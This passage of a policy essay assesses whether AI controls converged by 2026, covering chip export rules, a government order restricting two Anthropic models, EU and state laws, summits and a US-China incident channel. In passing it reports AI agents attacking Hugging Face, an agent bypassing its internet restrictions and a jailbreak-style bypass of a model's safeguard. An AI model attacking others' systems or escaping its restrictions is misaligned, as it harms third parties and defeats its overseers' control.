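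It also matters which part of nuclear history AI resembles. Hatz finds that researchers first focused on the 1940s and have more recently turned to the IAEA and later treaties. She notes that the best comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. In 1946 the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was determined to get them. By 1968 the two could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China in 2026 are in neither position, since both already build advanced AI and neither can yet use it to dominate the other.

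## Whether controls on AI have been converging since 2022

Governments have adopted many controls on AI since 2022, but adopting more controls doesn't necessarily make them converge. Controls converge if different states impose the same duties, check one another's compliance and enforce the rules together. The Montreal Protocol largely meets this test, because its members accept the same phase-out of ozone-depleting substances, report to one secretariat and restrict trade with non-members. AI controls have come close to meeting it only within the European Union.

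### Chips

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. It could do this without China's consent, but it needed help from allies because Dutch and Japanese companies make several of the most important machines. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced export licences for some of that equipment. Their rules overlap with the American ones, but each government decides alone which exports to allow.

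American policy has also changed direction several times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened export controls in late 2023 to make it harder for China to modernise its military, as it explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to much of the world, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In January 2026 the government relaxed the controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would now consider sales to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, and applicants must list remote users linked to China, Russia and several other countries.

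The next changes tightened the controls again. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need licences too, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). In November BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't buy. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

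The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The rule also covers companies from other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, and if one won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Chips already in place may need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer.

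The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* puts it at about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, presumably newer ones. At the speeds Scher and colleagues calculate, 750 H100s could complete the MIRI treaty's largest permitted training run in about 16 days. The American rule is therefore much looser than the treaty, and it restricts who may use the chips rather than what anyone may train.

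The rule also puts pressure on other governments. It requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American-headquartered companies. The Commerce Department says it could take measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure may lead several countries to impose similar duties, which would produce much of the information that treaty inspectors would want, though Washington would still decide what counts as a violation.

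China's foreign ministry said that the rule broke understandings between the two countries and that China would take necessary measures to defend its interests.

The United States did get some help with enforcement from nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. On 15 November all ten signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the declaration emphasises cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules, and that officials have proposed five working groups to carry it out. This is a step towards shared enforcement, although the countries have not agreed on common rules. The declaration doesn't name China, but a Chinese spokeswoman objected in response to "exclusive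 groupings".

### Models

Until June 2026, American export controls mainly covered chips and the tools for making them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it had a licence. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the order applied even to its own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

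Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and disagreed that this justified a recall. Two weeks later, a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 but didn't mention Fable 5. The same day, another developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

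The order is a clear example of sudden unilateral control. Within days of Fable 5's release, one government cut off users around the world, including citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. The order's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that it treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. The November rule looks more likely to survive a court challenge because it regulates the chips and how data centres use them.

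### Laws and voluntary promises

The EU's AI Act sets the same duties in 27 countries, with partly shared enforcement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Some duties have become similar without a treaty. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California has had a comparable requirement since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws make it harder for an American developer to keep an incident secret, but California doesn't have to share what it learns with the EU, and neither checks how well the other enforces its law.

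China has required companies to register many public-facing AI services with regulators since 2023. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) describes complex Chinese rules on the use of AI, although Trump said in November that China "has no guardrails". It also reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately limiting their models' hacking abilities. Xi has called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. China and the United States worry about some of the same dangers, but Chinese rules also control political speech, so they are an unlikely basis for shared law.

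The US government has mostly asked its AI companies for promises. Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. After a meeting on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed the first deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Missing these dates breaks no law, but everyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor.

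Companies have also restrained themselves, but inconsistently. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause after another agent bypassed its internet restrictions. No company's pause bound a competitor. The race models would predict Anthropic's change of policy, since a developer has less reason to stop if it expects others to continue.

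### Summits and the United Nations

International summits on AI have drawn many countries but created few obligations. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain didn't, so the two leading AI powers no longer endorsed the same text.

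According to the UN count, only seven states were part of all seven leading AI initiatives, and 118 were part of none. The first figure could not have been higher, because one of the initiatives was open only to the G7 countries. The 118 states left out are a more serious problem, since they make up well over half of the UN's members.

The General Assembly tried to include the other countries in August 2025 by creating a panel of 40 scientists and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can inform governments but can't tell them what to do, and neither body covers military AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls in an interview with Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013. But efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons recently suffered another setback. Dwan says that rich and poor countries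 also disagree about which of AI's dangers matter.

### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China, the two leading powers, matter most for any limit on frontier AI. Their officials first met for a government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

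In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. His colleague Jamieson Greer said export controls weren't on the agenda for AI (The Business Times, *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). At their summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

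The governments didn't say what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). But a week later the channel still wasn't operating, and the governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

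A working channel would need domestic reporting rules, because a government can't warn its rival about an incident that a company hasn't reported to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Experts suggested that an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital should require notification, and that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

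It may not want to, either. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a government $r$ in embarrassment. If it says nothing, there is a chance $d$ that the other side finds out anyway, and then the government suffers the same embarrassment plus a further cost $P$, because its silence makes the incident look like a deliberate attack. It does better to report the incident if

$$d(r+P)>r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d>\frac{r}{r+P}.$$

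If suspicion of an attack would harm the government four times as much as embarrassment, it should report any incident with more than a 20% chance of coming out. The channel would therefore work best for incidents that the victim is likely to notice, and worst for quiet break-ins like the one in Australia. Embarrassment may matter a lot in China, where, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, AI companies worry about their already weak reputations abroad.

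### The understanding on military AI

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. He said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer.

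VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry likewise mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every attack or only the operation as a whole. The rule would restrict little if one approval could cover a thousand attacks.

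TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Checking would be very hard, because a country attacked with a missile can't tell whether a person approved the launch. The Pentagon had also announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command can keep humans in charge of major operations, but the announcement gives Chinese planners a reason to want more than a verbal assurance.

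American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed AI in nuclear command systems before the summit, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*. The three leaders issued a joint declaration. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, and doesn't mention AI.

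Trump's position leaves some room for a bilateral deal. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). But he also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). By early December he was days away from his fourth meeting with Xi that year.

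### What followed the incidents of 2026

The public learned on 21 July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The main steps that followed were quick, and companies acting alone took the quickest ones.

| Step | Date | Days after 21 July | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations | 23 July | 2 | One company |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 28 | One company |
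| The United States and China agree to set up a channel | 25 September | 66 | Two states |
| Companies sign the White House accord | 29 September | 70 | Six American companies |

Two months is fast for an agreement between rivals. The hotline agreement after the Cuban missile crisis took eight months, and the Chernobyl conventions took five. But those were finished texts, and the AI channel still wasn't working nearly four months after the July announcement. The incidents may not have caused the agreement, since the governments had already discussed AI and wanted a successful summit, but they gave negotiators a concrete example of what the channel was for.

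The chip rule in November followed a different shock, the resignation days earlier of Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, said the scandal had prompted the rule. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and lawyers had long expected a rule, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows quite well, since officials had a proposal ready when the scandal drew attention to the issue. The result in this case was more unilateral control.

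### Early convergence, or rivalry with a telephone line

A gradualist can read these events as steps toward control. The United States and China have gone from one meeting in Geneva to a scheduled dialogue, and from a statement about nuclear weapons to one about all major military operations. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis happens. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. The ozone treaties began this way, with a convention that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

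The two countries also increasingly have the same problem. In October, researchers reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the agents came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. If both countries keep having incidents like this, each will want the other to believe its explanations, which gives them a practical reason to share information.

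Others see limited talks between countries that intend to remain rivals. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan told The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Chinese economist Cui Fan says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same.

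The test favours this second reading for now:

| Arrangement | Same duties? | Mutual checks? | Shared enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for 27 states | Yes, through EU bodies | Partly |
| American, Dutch and Japanese export controls | Some overlap | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | No | Promised |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | Not yet defined | No | No |
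| US–China understanding on military AI | Perhaps, but only in speech | No | No |

Most binding rules either apply to a government's own companies and market or are meant to hold back a rival. No rule limits what both the United States and China may build, and the states that have agreed to help one another with enforcement are helping to keep technology from China.

The lack of duties doesn't rule out the gradualist view, which is mainly about what happens next. A bigger problem is that the steps have not clearly built on one another. The two governments opened a dialogue on AI in May 2024, and Bessent announced a new one in November 2026. If officials had kept meeting in between, they might already have agreed on what counts as an incident.

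The channel could still be useful if the rivalry continues. The 1963 hotline gave Washington and Moscow a way to explain themselves in an emergency, although both kept building missiles for decades. An AI channel could likewise stop a runaway agent from starting a war without slowing either country's AI development.
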